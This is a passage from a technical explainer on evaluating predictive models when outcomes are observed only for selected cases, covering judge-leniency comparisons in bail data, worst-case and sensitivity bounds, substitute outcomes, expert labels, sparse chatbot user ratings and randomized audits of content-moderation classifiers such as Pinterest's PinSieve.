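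The researchers pooled the most lenient fifth of judges instead of relying on a single judge. These judges released 82.9% of defendants, and release rates in the other four fifths were 6.6 to 22.3 percentage points lower. The researchers then simulated detaining more of the defendants whom the most lenient fifth had released, in order of predicted risk, and compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

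| | Second most lenient fifth | Average of the four stricter fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Extra detention, compared with the most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 13.0 points |
| Resulting fall in missed appearances | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Fall if the same extra detention had followed the model's ranking | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Extra detention the model would need to match the judges | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |

Stricter judges did not always detain the next riskiest defendants. Judges in the second fifth could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of these detentions came from that group.

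### Lenient judges who are also more skilled

Contraction gives the model credit for any skill the lenient judges have. In the constructed example, suppose that 240 of the 1,000 people would fail to appear if released. The lenient judge detained 100 people, including 60 of the 240, leaving the 180 failures. A less perceptive judge who also detained 100 people might have included only 35 of the 240, leaving 205. If the model's 200 removals still included 90 failures, the final rate would be 11.5% instead of 9%, only slightly below the stricter judge's 12%.

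Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then predicting outcomes for people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangers missing from the record, the people they released would be safer than others with similar records, and the model would underestimate the risk for people released by stricter judges. The predictions were close to the actual outcomes for all four stricter groups of judges.

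Two opposite effects could also produce that match. Stricter judges detain more people, so if they use unrecorded information at all, those they release should also be safer than they look, which could hide a difference in skill. A second check avoids this problem by comparing each judge's decisions across groups of cases, because the same judge often released more people in some groups than in others. If unrecorded information strongly influenced these decisions, the failure rate at a given level of predicted risk should change with the judge's release rate. A release rate 10 points above the judge's own average went with a failure rate only 0.12 points higher, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

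They also tested whether the judges' unrecorded information improved their decisions. They trained another model to predict the judges' decisions from the records alone, so its predictions left out whatever a judge had noticed in court. If those observations helped, detaining people in order of their predicted chance of detention should work worse than the judges' real decisions, but it worked better. With the second fifth's 6.6 points of extra detention, it would have reduced missed appearances by 13.4%, compared with the 9.9% those judges achieved. Averaging many judges' opinions could explain some of this improvement, but models trained on individual judges' cases also outperformed the actual decisions. On average, the unrecorded information seems to have made these judges' decisions worse.

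### Results that depend on imputed outcomes

None of the results so far required the researchers to guess how a detained person would have behaved. They correspond to a policy of warning judges before a risky release, which could only increase detention. The researchers estimate that detaining an extra 1% of defendants this way would reduce missed appearances by nearly 5% if judges heeded every warning.

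The study's best-known figures come from a different simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants and decides whom to release. The model would release some people whom the judges detained, so their outcomes are unknown. The researchers estimated these outcomes from a separate set of released defendants with similar records. This method, outcome modelling, assumes that selection depends only on recorded information. In the published version, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) report that the model could reduce missed appearances by up to 24.7% with no change in detention, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed appearances.

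A policy that keeps the release rate fixed detains some risky people whom the judges released and releases an equal number of safer-looking people whom they detained. Outcomes are known for the first group but imputed for the second. Most of the gain came from detaining the first group, so most of it doesn't depend on imputation.

The researchers also recalculated the result under a very pessimistic assumption. At each level of predicted risk, they found the share of defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released, and gave that share of all defendants the usual failure rate. They assumed that everyone else would fail to appear. The reduction in missed appearances was then 58.3% of the original estimate, or about 14%, and the reduction in detention was 44.2% of the original, or about 19%. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on what detained people would have done if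 released, but the simulation still shows a benefit even if everyone the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear. Achieving these reductions would also require judges to follow the model's recommendations.

The study's national results have less support because the dataset didn't identify the judges, which made contraction impossible. The researchers repeated the simulation with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, counting either a missed appearance or a new arrest as a failure. They estimated 18.8% fewer failures at the same release rate, or 24.5% less detention at the same failure rate. These estimates again rely on imputed outcomes.

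### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction works only at release rates below those of the most lenient judges. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone.

Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of similar caseloads see misconduct in 26%, 29% and 32% of the people they release. A straight line through these points reaches 35% at a release rate of 100%, where there is no selection, so 35% is the estimated misconduct rate for the whole population. The estimate would be higher if misconduct rose more steeply above a release rate of 90%. Judges with release rates close to 100% are therefore the most useful. If a judge releases 98% of defendants, the outcomes of the other 2% can change the population rate by at most 2 percentage points.

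To measure an algorithm's error rates, the researchers extrapolate two quantities for each racial group. One is μ, the share of the group who would commit misconduct if released. The other is ρ, the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would recommend releasing. The algorithm's recommendation T, which is 1 for release and 0 for detention, is known for everyone. For each group, this gives

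release rate among people who would commit misconduct = ρ / μ,

release rate among people who would not = (E[T] − ρ) / (1 − μ).

Arnold and colleagues applied this to 595,186 New York cases from the same five years, heard by 268 judges. They counted both missed appearances and new arrests as misconduct. Their algorithm didn't use race, ethnicity or gender, and they set its threshold so that it recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the share that the judges released.

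| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the algorithm recommends release (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct (ρ / μ) | 65% | 49% |

The algorithm would release 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct but only 49% of the Black defendants who would. The gap among defendants who would not commit misconduct was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers averaged the two gaps, weighting them by how common misconduct is, and estimated that the algorithm would release white defendants at a rate 7.9 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This accounts for about three quarters of the overall 10.4-point difference in recommended release rates.

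The labelled-only estimate, based on released defendants alone, was 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Selection therefore had little effect on this comparison, but establishing that required the extrapolation.

In the working-paper version, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) note that the method doesn't require judges to agree about who is risky. A strict judge can release some people whom a lenient judge would detain. But the trend among judges with high release rates must still extrapolate to the right value at a 100% release rate. If the judges who release 90% of defendants are also better at choosing whom to detain than those who release 80%, the line will be too flat and the estimate too low.

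### When differences between judges determine the answer

Neither contraction nor extrapolation requires a formula for how judges use unrecorded information. With a further assumption about that, differences between decision-makers can reveal the exact probability of failure for each kind of case, and therefore a model's error rate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* sets out the conditions. It treats the assignment of cases as an instrumental variable, which affects whether a label appears but has no other connection with the outcome. This requires that:

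- decision-makers differ in how often they accept cases with the same recorded features;
- among such cases, the assignment to a decision-maker is unrelated to the unrecorded information and to the true outcome;
- the decision-maker affects the recorded label only by determining whether it appears.

These conditions aren't enough for an exact answer. The additional one, "no unmeasured common effect modifiers", is easiest to understand with two judges. Among people with the same record, the extra people whom the lenient judge releases must fail as often, on average, as the whole group would. Let Z identify the judge, and let S be 1 for people the judge releases. The probability of failure for people with record x is then

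η(x) = Cov(S·Y, Z | x) / Cov(S, Z | x).

With two judges, this is the difference between the shares of their caseloads that fail, divided by the difference between their release rates. Suppose that for one type of record, the lenient judge releases 90% of people and 18% of the caseload fail to appear, while the strict judge releases 70% and 12% fail to appear. The formula gives (18 − 12) / (90 − 70), or 30%.

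But 30% is impossible, because the people the lenient judge released account for 18 percentage points and the 10% that judge detained could add at most another 10, for a maximum of 28%. The additional condition must therefore be false in this example. The extra people the lenient judge releases are riskier than the group as a whole, as we would expect if both judges use unrecorded information to detain the riskiest people first.

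The condition holds if the data include everything that predicts the outcome, or if the unrecorded influences on the decision are independent of those on the outcome. It also holds if unrecorded information changes the probability of acceptance by the same amount for every decision-maker, for instance if a tattoo reduces the chance of release by 15 percentage points in every courtroom. The researchers consider the condition implausible in many settings. Without it, the data give only a range of possible values.

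They tested both approaches for training classifiers, using 10,459 home-loan applications with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers whose decisions depended partly on a hidden variable related to repayment, then deleted the labels of rejected applicants. Weighting by recorded features was about as accurate as making no correction. The classifier trained on ranges did better, and its advantage grew as the hidden variable became more influential. It even outperformed the classifier trained with the exact formula in simulations designed to satisfy the formula's condition. The researchers suggest this is because a ratio of two covariances is hard to estimate. If two judges have nearly the same release rate, the denominator is close to zero, so a small error in it can greatly change the estimate.

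### Limits on comparing decision-makers

In many settings, nobody assigns cases at random. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) applies contraction to online loans funded by crowds of investors. The researchers compared loan requests with similar amounts, maximum interest rates, credit grades and lengths of credit history. They tested whether each loan's default risk, as predicted from its recorded characteristics, was related to the crowd's tolerance for risk, and found no evidence that it was. The Kleinberg study used the same kind of test.

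Such a test can detect only differences in recorded risk. If bolder investors chose borrowers who were safer for reasons missing from the data, their loans could still pass the test. In medicine, the doctors who order the most tests may be specialists with sicker patients, and their records may not show how much sicker. Even a small difference between caseloads can matter. In the constructed bail example, the model's advantage of 9% against 12% would disappear if the lenient judge's defendants were 3 percentage points safer.

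The most lenient decision-maker also needs a large caseload. With 1,000 cases, the 95% margin of error on the 9% failure rate is about 1.8 percentage points. With 100 cases it would be about 5.6 points, too wide to distinguish the model from the judge with a 12% failure rate. Judges with few cases are also more likely to have an extreme release rate by chance. The judge who appears most lenient may only have been assigned easier cases, which would make the model look better than it is. Pooling the most lenient fifth of judges, as in New York, reduces both problems but lowers the highest release rate that the evaluator can study.

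Contraction provides no information above that release rate. In New York the limit was 82.9%, so the method can't show whether a policy of releasing 90% would be safe. It also doesn't help with types of defendant whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes recording such defendants as failures, on the assumption that experts who consistently agree are right. This may be reasonable when the agreement comes from expertise, but if the judges share a prejudice, a model that repeats it will score well.

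These methods need more than one decision-maker, so they can't help a platform that relies on a single classifier to choose which posts its moderators read.

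## Bounds and outside information when selection depends on the outcome

An evaluator with data from only one decision-maker can still put bounds on a model's overall error rate, because the error rate on the unlabelled cases must be between 0% and 100%.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose that a share p of all cases have labels and that the model is wrong on a share e of those. The labelled cases add pe to the overall error rate. The unlabelled cases add nothing if the model is right about all of them, and 1 − p if it is wrong about all of them. The true error rate must therefore satisfy

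pe ≤ E[L] ≤ pe + (1 − p).

If 60% of cases are labelled and a model is wrong on 10% of those, its error rate across all cases is between 6% and 46%, because it could be right or wrong on all of the unlabelled cases. The economist Charles Manski developed such worst-case bounds in work published from 1989 onwards. They hold however the selector chose which cases to label. Every value within the bounds is consistent with the labels, so narrowing them requires an assumption or more information.

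The interval is always as wide as the unlabelled share. Collecting more labels by the same rule makes e more precise but leaves the width unchanged. For the platform that reviews 2% of its posts and finds the classifier wrong on 16% of those, the interval runs from 0.3% to 98.3%.

Sensitivity has worst-case bounds too. In the 500-patient screening study, doctors did not biopsy 25 of the patients with abnormal scans and 360 of those with normal scans. Sensitivity would be lowest if all 360 had the disease and none of the 25 did, which gives 50 out of 415, or 12%. It would be highest if all 25 had the disease and none of the 360 did, which gives 75 out of 80, or 94%.

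Bounds on the difference between two models' error rates can be much tighter than the bounds on either rate alone. In the earlier example of an incumbent classifier and its possible replacement, moderators had read 500 of 10,000 posts, so the bounds on each classifier's error rate are 95 percentage points apart. But the two classifiers disagree on only 150 of the unread posts, and on the rest they are either both right or both wrong. The new classifier gets 10 more of the read posts right, so overall it could get as many as 160 more posts right than the incumbent, or as many as 140 fewer. Its error rate is therefore between 1.6 points lower and 1.4 points higher than the incumbent's.

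### Limiting how different the unlabelled cases can be

The lower bound of 12% for the screening study requires every unbiopsied patient with a normal scan to be ill and every one with an abnormal scan to be healthy, which nobody would believe. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the evaluator choose a more plausible limit. Let η₁(x) be the share of positives among labelled cases with features x, and let δ(x) be the amount by which the share among unlabelled cases with the same features exceeds it. The share among all cases with those features is then

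η(x) = η₁(x) + (1 − π(x)) · δ(x).

Setting δ to zero amounts to assuming selection on recorded information, and letting δ take any possible value gives the worst-case bounds. An evaluator might choose something in between, such as that unlabelled cases are positive at between half and twice the rate of labelled cases with the same features. Recalculating an estimate under a range of such assumptions is called sensitivity analysis. For the screening study, with the scan result as the only feature, it gives:

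| Disease rate among unbiopsied patients, compared with biopsied patients with the same scan result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 57% | 91% |
| Between half and twice as high | 38% to 73% | 88% to 94% |
| Anything | 12% to 94% | 41% to 94% |

The lower figure of 38% comes from doubling the disease rate among unbiopsied patients with normal scans, from 12.5% to 25%, and halving it among those with abnormal scans. The range in the middle row excludes the uncorrected sensitivity of 91%, so defending that figure requires assuming a larger difference than that row allows. These ranges leave out sampling error, which is considerable because the 12.5% comes from five patients.

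Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which became loans. They assumed that unfunded applicants would default at least as often as funded applicants with the same features, and at most Γ times as often.

With Γ = 1, the credit score had a mean squared error of 0.143 and an AUROC of 0.637. With Γ = 1.5, the AUROC could be between 0.575 and 0.705. With Γ = 2, the mean squared error could be between 0.138 and 0.182. The error can fall below 0.143, even though the assumption only adds defaults, because an extra default reduces the squared error for any applicant whom the model scores above 50%. An error of 0.143 is oddly high for loans with a 2% default rate, since predicting 2% for everyone would give about 0.02. Either the score greatly exaggerates risk or the test sample had many more defaults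 than the bank's loans as a whole.

An evaluator can also ask how large Γ must be to overturn a conclusion. With Γ = 1, the score's mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. The two groups' intervals begin to overlap at Γ = 1.69. Doubting that the difference is real therefore requires arguing that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones, and that the extra defaults would raise the error for richer applicants and lower it for poorer ones.

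The labelled data contain no information about Γ. Many older sensitivity analyses instead limit how strongly unrecorded information affected who got a label. Rambachan and colleagues show that those limits imply limits on the outcomes, and they argue that the older limits are hard to judge when people made the decisions. If cases went to several decision-makers as if at random, an evaluator can also calculate worst-case bounds from each decision-maker's caseload and keep only the values that all the bounds allow.

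### Substitute outcomes recorded for everyone

A lender may be able to see whether a rejected applicant defaulted on another debt, such as a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues show how to derive bounds from such a substitute for the missing outcome. They assume that the substitute matches the true outcome equally often among labelled and unlabelled cases with the same features.

Suppose that card default and loan default agree for 95% of accepted applicants with a certain record, and that 8% of similar rejected applicants defaulted on a card. If the two outcomes also disagree for 5% of these rejected applicants, between 3% and 13% of them would have defaulted on the loan. Without the card data, the range would be 0% to 100%. The assumed 5% could be wrong if, for example, rejected applicants tend to protect their card and let other debts go unpaid.

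In their electrocardiogram (ECG) study, Schubert and colleagues compared two groups of visits to an American emergency department: 2,437 that led to cardiac catheterization within ten days and 65,854 that led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. For the untested patients, they used a major cardiac event within 30 days as a substitute outcome. Some of these events had causes other than a missed blockage, and some missed blockages caused no event.

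An ECG shows some kinds of heart disease much better than others. A characteristic ECG pattern defines STEMI, one type of heart attack. Unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but blood tests detect no muscle damage, can occur with a normal ECG. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition on a Chinese dataset in which every patient had had an invasive examination of the coronary arteries. On held-out patients from that dataset, the models detected their respective conditions with AUROCs of 0.908 for STEMI and 0.618 for unstable angina. The researchers then tested all the models on the American patients.

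| Condition the model learned to detect | Stent or bypass, catheterized patients | Cardiac event, catheterized patients | Cardiac event, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

The first column is the obvious test, since it uses the outcome that doctors recorded for patients they tested. A hospital relying on it would choose the model that predicts any acute coronary syndrome, which was barely better than chance among untested patients. About 70% of the acute coronary syndromes in that model's training data were unstable angina. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth with the lowest unstable-angina scores had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

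Part of this comes from the change of outcome. When the researchers used cardiac events in both groups, the blocked-artery model was already ahead among catheterized patients, though by much less. Treatment could have affected those events, so this comparison is imperfect too. Death is a more reliable substitute, because no doctor has to order a test to detect it. The three models trained on the American catheterized patients had AUROCs of only 0.387 to 0.442 for death within 30 days among untested patients.

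In the simulation, weighting helped only when it used information the doctors had. A model trained on tested patients had an AUROC of 0.378 among untested patients. Weighting the training cases using the probability of a test given the model's input left the AUROC at 0.378. Using the true probability, which also depended on a clinical sign missing from the model's input, raised it to 0.638.

### Known prevalence and other constraints

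Health agencies often publish estimates of how common a disease is. Suppose that 16% of patients like those in the screening study have the disease, or 80 of the 500. The biopsies found 55 of them, so the other 25 must be among the unbiopsied patients. Sensitivity is then 63% if all 25 had normal scans and 94% if all 25 had abnormal ones. This range is much narrower than 12% to 94%, and it requires no assumption about how doctors chose whom to biopsy. But it depends heavily on the prevalence estimate. If the disease affected 23% of the patients instead, the range would be 43% to 65%.

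Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, used a known prevalence to predict breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under from UK Biobank, a large British health study. About 51% of them had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those received a cancer diagnosis. Published statistics suggested a rate of 2% for all the women, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among those who had no mammogram.

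That average doesn't show which of the untested women are at risk, so the researchers also modelled the decision to test. In their model, a woman's risk depends on her recorded features and an unrecorded factor. Her chance of a mammogram rises with her risk, but some features can also affect that chance directly, as age does under Britain's screening policy. The selection model that the economist James Heckman published in the 1970s is a special case of this model. Without further constraints, Heckman's model can separate risk from testing habits only through the mathematical form the analyst assumes, and the results are often imprecise.

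Besides the prevalence, the researchers added an "expertise constraint", the assumption that certain features affect testing only through risk. For instance, they assumed that height affects a woman's chance of a mammogram only by changing her risk of cancer. They didn't assume this for race, deprivation, genetic risk or age. They proved that fixing one parameter at its true value never makes the estimates of the others less precise on average, but this guarantee doesn't hold if the constraint is wrong.

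Without the prevalence figure, the model's estimates implied that cancer risk rises and then falls with age before 45, which contradicts medical evidence. Britain invites women for screening from age 50, so younger women who have a mammogram are often at unusually high risk. Including the prevalence figure kept the model from extending this high risk to untested young women, and the estimated risk then rose with age.

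Some untested women came back for a later visit, which provided a partial check. Among those the model had placed in the highest-risk fifth, 4.1% had developed cancer by then, compared with 1.6% in the lowest-risk fifth. However, the women who came back may not be typical of those who didn't. The prevalence figure comes from national statistics, which may not fit the study's participants and which count only diagnosed cancers.

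### Agreement among experts

One way to fill in missing labels is to treat a decision that experts consistently make as the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* tests this on reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. The records show whether a child went into foster care only if staff chose to investigate the report. The researchers trained a model to predict the staff's decisions. If the predicted chance of investigation was below 5%, they recorded the outcome as negative.

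This made little difference on the real data, because staff dismissed few reports with that much certainty. The researchers then altered the data so that staff confidently dismissed many more reports and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the dismissed ones. Testing it on investigated reports did not reveal this failure, but adding the staff's decisions to the test set did.

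Usually only one expert sees each case, so the records don't directly show whether experts agree. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) estimate agreement indirectly. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then calculate how much each expert's past decisions influenced each prediction. If a prediction is confident and many experts contributed to it, they infer that the experts would agree.

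De-Arteaga and colleagues say that the observed data alone can't confirm that experts are right when they agree. A test set that includes the experts' decisions as labels therefore partly measures how closely a model imitates the experts.

### Expert judgements of outcomes nobody observed

Experts can also estimate what would have happened in a particular case. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* does this for 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support (867 patients) or organ failure or another cardiac arrest had occurred first (562 patients). Of the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 726 regained consciousness and left hospital, so the worst-case bounds on the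 recovery rate are 29% and 86%.

Three to five experts read a summary of each uncertain case and chose one of seven probability ranges for recovery. Most of their answers were 1% or lower. If the experts are right, the true recovery rate is near its lower bound.

The researchers trained neural networks on the known outcomes and varied how strongly the training favoured matching the experts' estimates for the other patients. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

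| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from expert estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate pressure to match experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong pressure to match experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models look equivalent on AUROC alone, though the first gives the uncertain patients a far higher chance of recovery than the experts did. Matching the experts made predictions less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Predicting 68% for every one of these patients would give a Brier score of 0.218, better than either model that used expert estimates. With only nine early clinical variables, the models probably couldn't distinguish many patients who recovered from those the experts considered hopeless.

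The researchers treat the estimates as expert beliefs, not true outcomes. The experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew life support, and if that pessimism is wrong, the experts' estimates would reinforce the mistake.

### User ratings of language models

Chatbot users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, but few do, and those who got a bad answer may be more likely to bother. Labelling then depends directly on the outcome. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and receives 120 thumbs-up and 240 thumbs-down. At least two very different situations could produce these numbers:

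| | Few bad answers, many complaints | Many bad answers, few complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of good answers that users rate | 1.5% | 3% |
| Bad answers | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of bad answers that users rate | 12% | 4% |
| Thumbs-up | 120 | 120 |
| Thumbs-down | 240 | 240 |

There are three unknowns, namely the share of good answers q and the two rating rates, but only two counts. Collecting ten times as many ratings would multiply both counts by ten and leave the same ambiguity. The missing piece is κ, the rating rate for bad answers divided by the rate for good ones. If users always rate honestly, then

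q / (1 − q) = κ × thumbs-up / thumbs-down.

In the table, κ is 8 in the first situation and 1.33 in the second, which gives 80% and 40% good answers.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested whether rough knowledge of the rating rates is enough to estimate the share of good answers. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with four model answers per prompt and a GPT-4 score for each answer. They counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as good, which made 62.5% of the answers good. They grouped the prompts into 18 topics and simulated users who rated between 2% and 12% of the good answers, depending on the topic. These users rated bad answers more often than good ones, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum. The table gives the error in the estimated share of good answers, in percentage points.

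| Maximum κ | Plain average of ratings | Weighted by topic | Bayesian model, weak priors | Bayesian model, informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the lower figure in the results is 2.5, so the 25 appears to be missing its decimal point. Weighting by topic corrects for some topics attracting more ratings, but not for users rating bad answers more often than good ones within a topic. The model in the last column used priors (assumed ranges of plausible values) for the two rating rates and was off by 4 to 13 points, although it did worse than the plain average when users rated good and bad answers equally often. With a maximum κ of 10, the four Bayesian models without informative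 priors were off by 22 to 33 points.

In 50 repetitions with a maximum κ of 10, the informative model's 95% intervals always included the true value, but they were typically about 40 points wide. Comparing how well the models predicted the ratings would have been little help in choosing between them. The informative model predicted the ratings best, but a model that assumed equal rating rates within each topic did almost as well, even though its estimate of the true quality was off by 26 points.

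### Where priors on rating rates could come from

Morandi and Viswanathan centred their prior for the rating rate of good answers on 7%, the midpoint of the range from which they simulated it. Their prior for κ was centred on 2.5, which was also well within the simulated range when κ could reach 10. The experiment therefore shows that roughly correct priors help, but an operator would still have to find such priors.

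They suggest reading the priors off a product's dashboard. The dashboard shows how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down arrive, but converting those counts into rating rates requires a guess about the share of good answers, which is the quantity being estimated. As a shortcut, they assume that about half the answers are good, which makes κ equal to the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. With that value of κ, the formula above gives 50% good answers whatever the counts.

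They argue that this isn't circular, because their priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess. But wide priors also leave a wide range of answers. In their experiment the true value was 62.5%, so answering 50% without using the ratings would have been off by 12.5 points, about the same as the informative model at its worst.

They also cite industry surveys that put the ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6. That ratio depends on how good the products were as well as how readily users complain, so it isn't an estimate of κ. Even if it were, the 120 thumbs-up and 240 thumbs-down in the example would be consistent with anything from 43% to 75% good answers. A better source would be an audit in which people judge a random sample of answers, whether or not users rated them.

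Morandi and Viswanathan cite work on recommender systems from 2009 and 2016 that corrected for this problem by weighting ratings by their estimated chance of appearing, or by changing the prediction model. The Yahoo! radio survey described earlier suggests that priors don't transfer easily between products. Its listeners more often said they rate songs they love than songs they hate, so κ was probably below 1. An evaluator using a prior centred on 2.5 would have adjusted the ratings upwards, although the randomly picked songs showed that the ratings were already too high.

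## Random audits of cases the model would leave unlabelled

The platform in the 10,000-post example can estimate how many violations its classifier misses by having moderators read a random sample of the 9,500 unflagged posts, selected by computer. This does not require modelling how its moderators or users behave.

As with the withheld alerts described earlier, the evaluator sets the labelling probabilities instead of estimating them. A computer gives each unflagged post an audit probability q, then draws a random number to decide whether a moderator reads it. The draw does not depend on whether the post breaks the rules, or on anything a moderator might notice that the database omits, so selection is on recorded information by design. As long as q is above zero for every unflagged post, inverse probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate by counting each flagged post once and each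 audited post 1/q times.

A random draw keeps human judgement out of which cases are selected, but judgement can still affect which of them get labelled. Moderators may skip posts in a language they read poorly, or loan officers may turn away some of the applicants drawn for a trial loan. A careful audit follows up every selected case and counts the ones that never got a label.

### What to log

An audit can be useless a year later if nobody recorded how each label arose. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PINSIEVE*, describe a content-review system at Pinterest that stores this information with each item. An evaluator needs at least:

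- the score, the threshold and the model version, which together determine whether the system flagged the case;
- the reason for the label, such as a flag, an audit or a user report;
- the audit probability at the time of the draw, since the rule that sets it may change later.

Evaluators need to know why each post was labelled, but that information is easily lost. In the earlier variation on the 10,000-post example, users reported 50 of the 200 violations that the classifier missed. If moderators read all the reported posts and audit 10% of the remaining unflagged ones, they should find about 15 of the other 150 violations. The correct estimate counts the 50 once and the 15 ten times, which gives 200. An evaluator who didn't know which labels came from reports might count all 65 ten times, which would give 650 missed violations and a recall of 38% instead of the true 67%. Counting them all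 once would give a recall of 86%.

If the platform keeps good records, it can also use the audit labels to evaluate other models. The replacement classifier discussed earlier flagged 150 posts that moderators had never read. A 10% audit would have covered about 15 of them, including about 12 violations, even if it took place before anyone built the new classifier. The comparison is fair only if nobody used those labels to build the new classifier.

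### Auditing the 10,000 posts

A 10% audit means reading 950 of the 9,500 unflagged posts, which should turn up about 20 violations. Counting each of them ten times gives an estimate of 200 missed violations. If M is the true number missed, the standard error of the estimate is

√(M · (1 − q) / q),

or about 42. Two standard errors either way gives roughly 118 to 282 missed violations. The classifier caught 400, so its estimated recall is 67%, with a range of about 59% to 77%.

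A 1% audit, or 95 posts, should find about 2 violations. Each one counts a hundred times in the estimated total, which has a standard error of about 141. There is a 13% chance that the audit finds none, in which case the platform would estimate its recall at 100%.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many missed violations the audit finds, and moderators have to read about 48 unflagged posts to find each one. If violations were ten times rarer, with 40 flagged and 20 missed, a 10% audit would find only about 2 of the missed ones. To estimate the number missed with the same relative precision as before, moderators would have to read about 5,000 unflagged posts, which is more than half of all unflagged posts.

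Scores can make the audit more efficient, because the missed violations probably aren't spread evenly over the unflagged posts. Suppose the 1,900 highest-scoring unflagged posts, a fifth of the total, contain 160 of the 200 missed violations. The platform could then draw half of its 950 audits from those posts and half from the other 7,600. Each violation found in the first group would count 4 times, and each one found in the second would count 16 times. The standard error would fall to 33. An audit that sampled all unflagged posts at the same rate would need about 1,500 posts to match that.

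| Audit of unflagged posts | Posts read | Violations found, on average | Standard error of number missed | Rough range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, evenly | 95 | 2 | 141 | 36% to 94% |
| 10%, evenly | 950 | 20 | 42 | 59% to 77% |
| 10%, half from the top fifth | 950 | 42.5 | 33 | 60% to 75% |
| 10%, nine tenths from the top fifth | 950 | 72.5 | 58 | 56% to 82% |

The last row shows that finding more violations doesn't always help. Only 95 of its audits come from the lower-scoring posts, so a single violation found there counts 80 times, and the estimate depends heavily on whether the audit happens to find one. (Active testing takes the idea further by letting a model choose which cases to label.)

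### PinSieve's estimated miss rate

PinSieve handles items that simpler models can't confidently classify. A vision-language model, which processes an image together with its text, scores each item for one kind of low-quality content. Items that score below a threshold pass automatically and get labels mainly through audits. The rest go to human reviewers, who by default label all of them.

Gao and colleagues estimate the miss rate, the share of truly low-quality items that pass, as

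Σ (w · Y over labelled items that passed) / Σ (w · Y over all labelled items),

where Y is 1 for a low-quality item and w is one divided by the probability that the item got a label. For the 10% audit of the 10,000 posts, this is 200 / (200 + 400), or 33%, which is 100% minus the recall. Without the weights it would be 20 / (20 + 400), or 5%.

Pinterest ran the model alongside its predecessor for three weeks before switching over. The share of items that passed automatically then rose from 20.48% to 41.99%. The audits make this result convincing. A model can pass more items simply by missing more of the bad ones, but the estimated miss rate was 13.18%, slightly lower than under the old model. This rate covers only the items that reached PinSieve, so it leaves out any low-quality content that the simpler models had already let through. The paper doesn't give the number of misses the audits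 found, so it is hard to tell whether the slight fall was more than chance.

The researchers also clip extreme weights, which means capping them at a maximum. Clipping makes an estimate more stable, but here it also biases the miss rate downwards. The large weights belong to audited items that passed, while reviewed items have a weight of 1, so a cap reduces the estimated number of misses without changing the number of catches. In the 1% audit of the 10,000 posts, capping the weights at 20 would make the 2 missed violations in the audit count as 40 instead of 200, and the estimated recall would be 91%. The effect on Pinterest's figure depends on the cap, which the paper doesn't give.

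Weighted estimates also helped to identify dangerous ways of retraining the model. In an offline test on one month of data, the researchers let the lowest-scoring half of items pass. A version retrained on examples the model had got wrong missed 72% of the low-quality items, compared with 16% for a version retrained on a representative sample. The researchers suggest that training on known errors overfits to what the selective labels happened to reveal.

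### Measuring everything that users see

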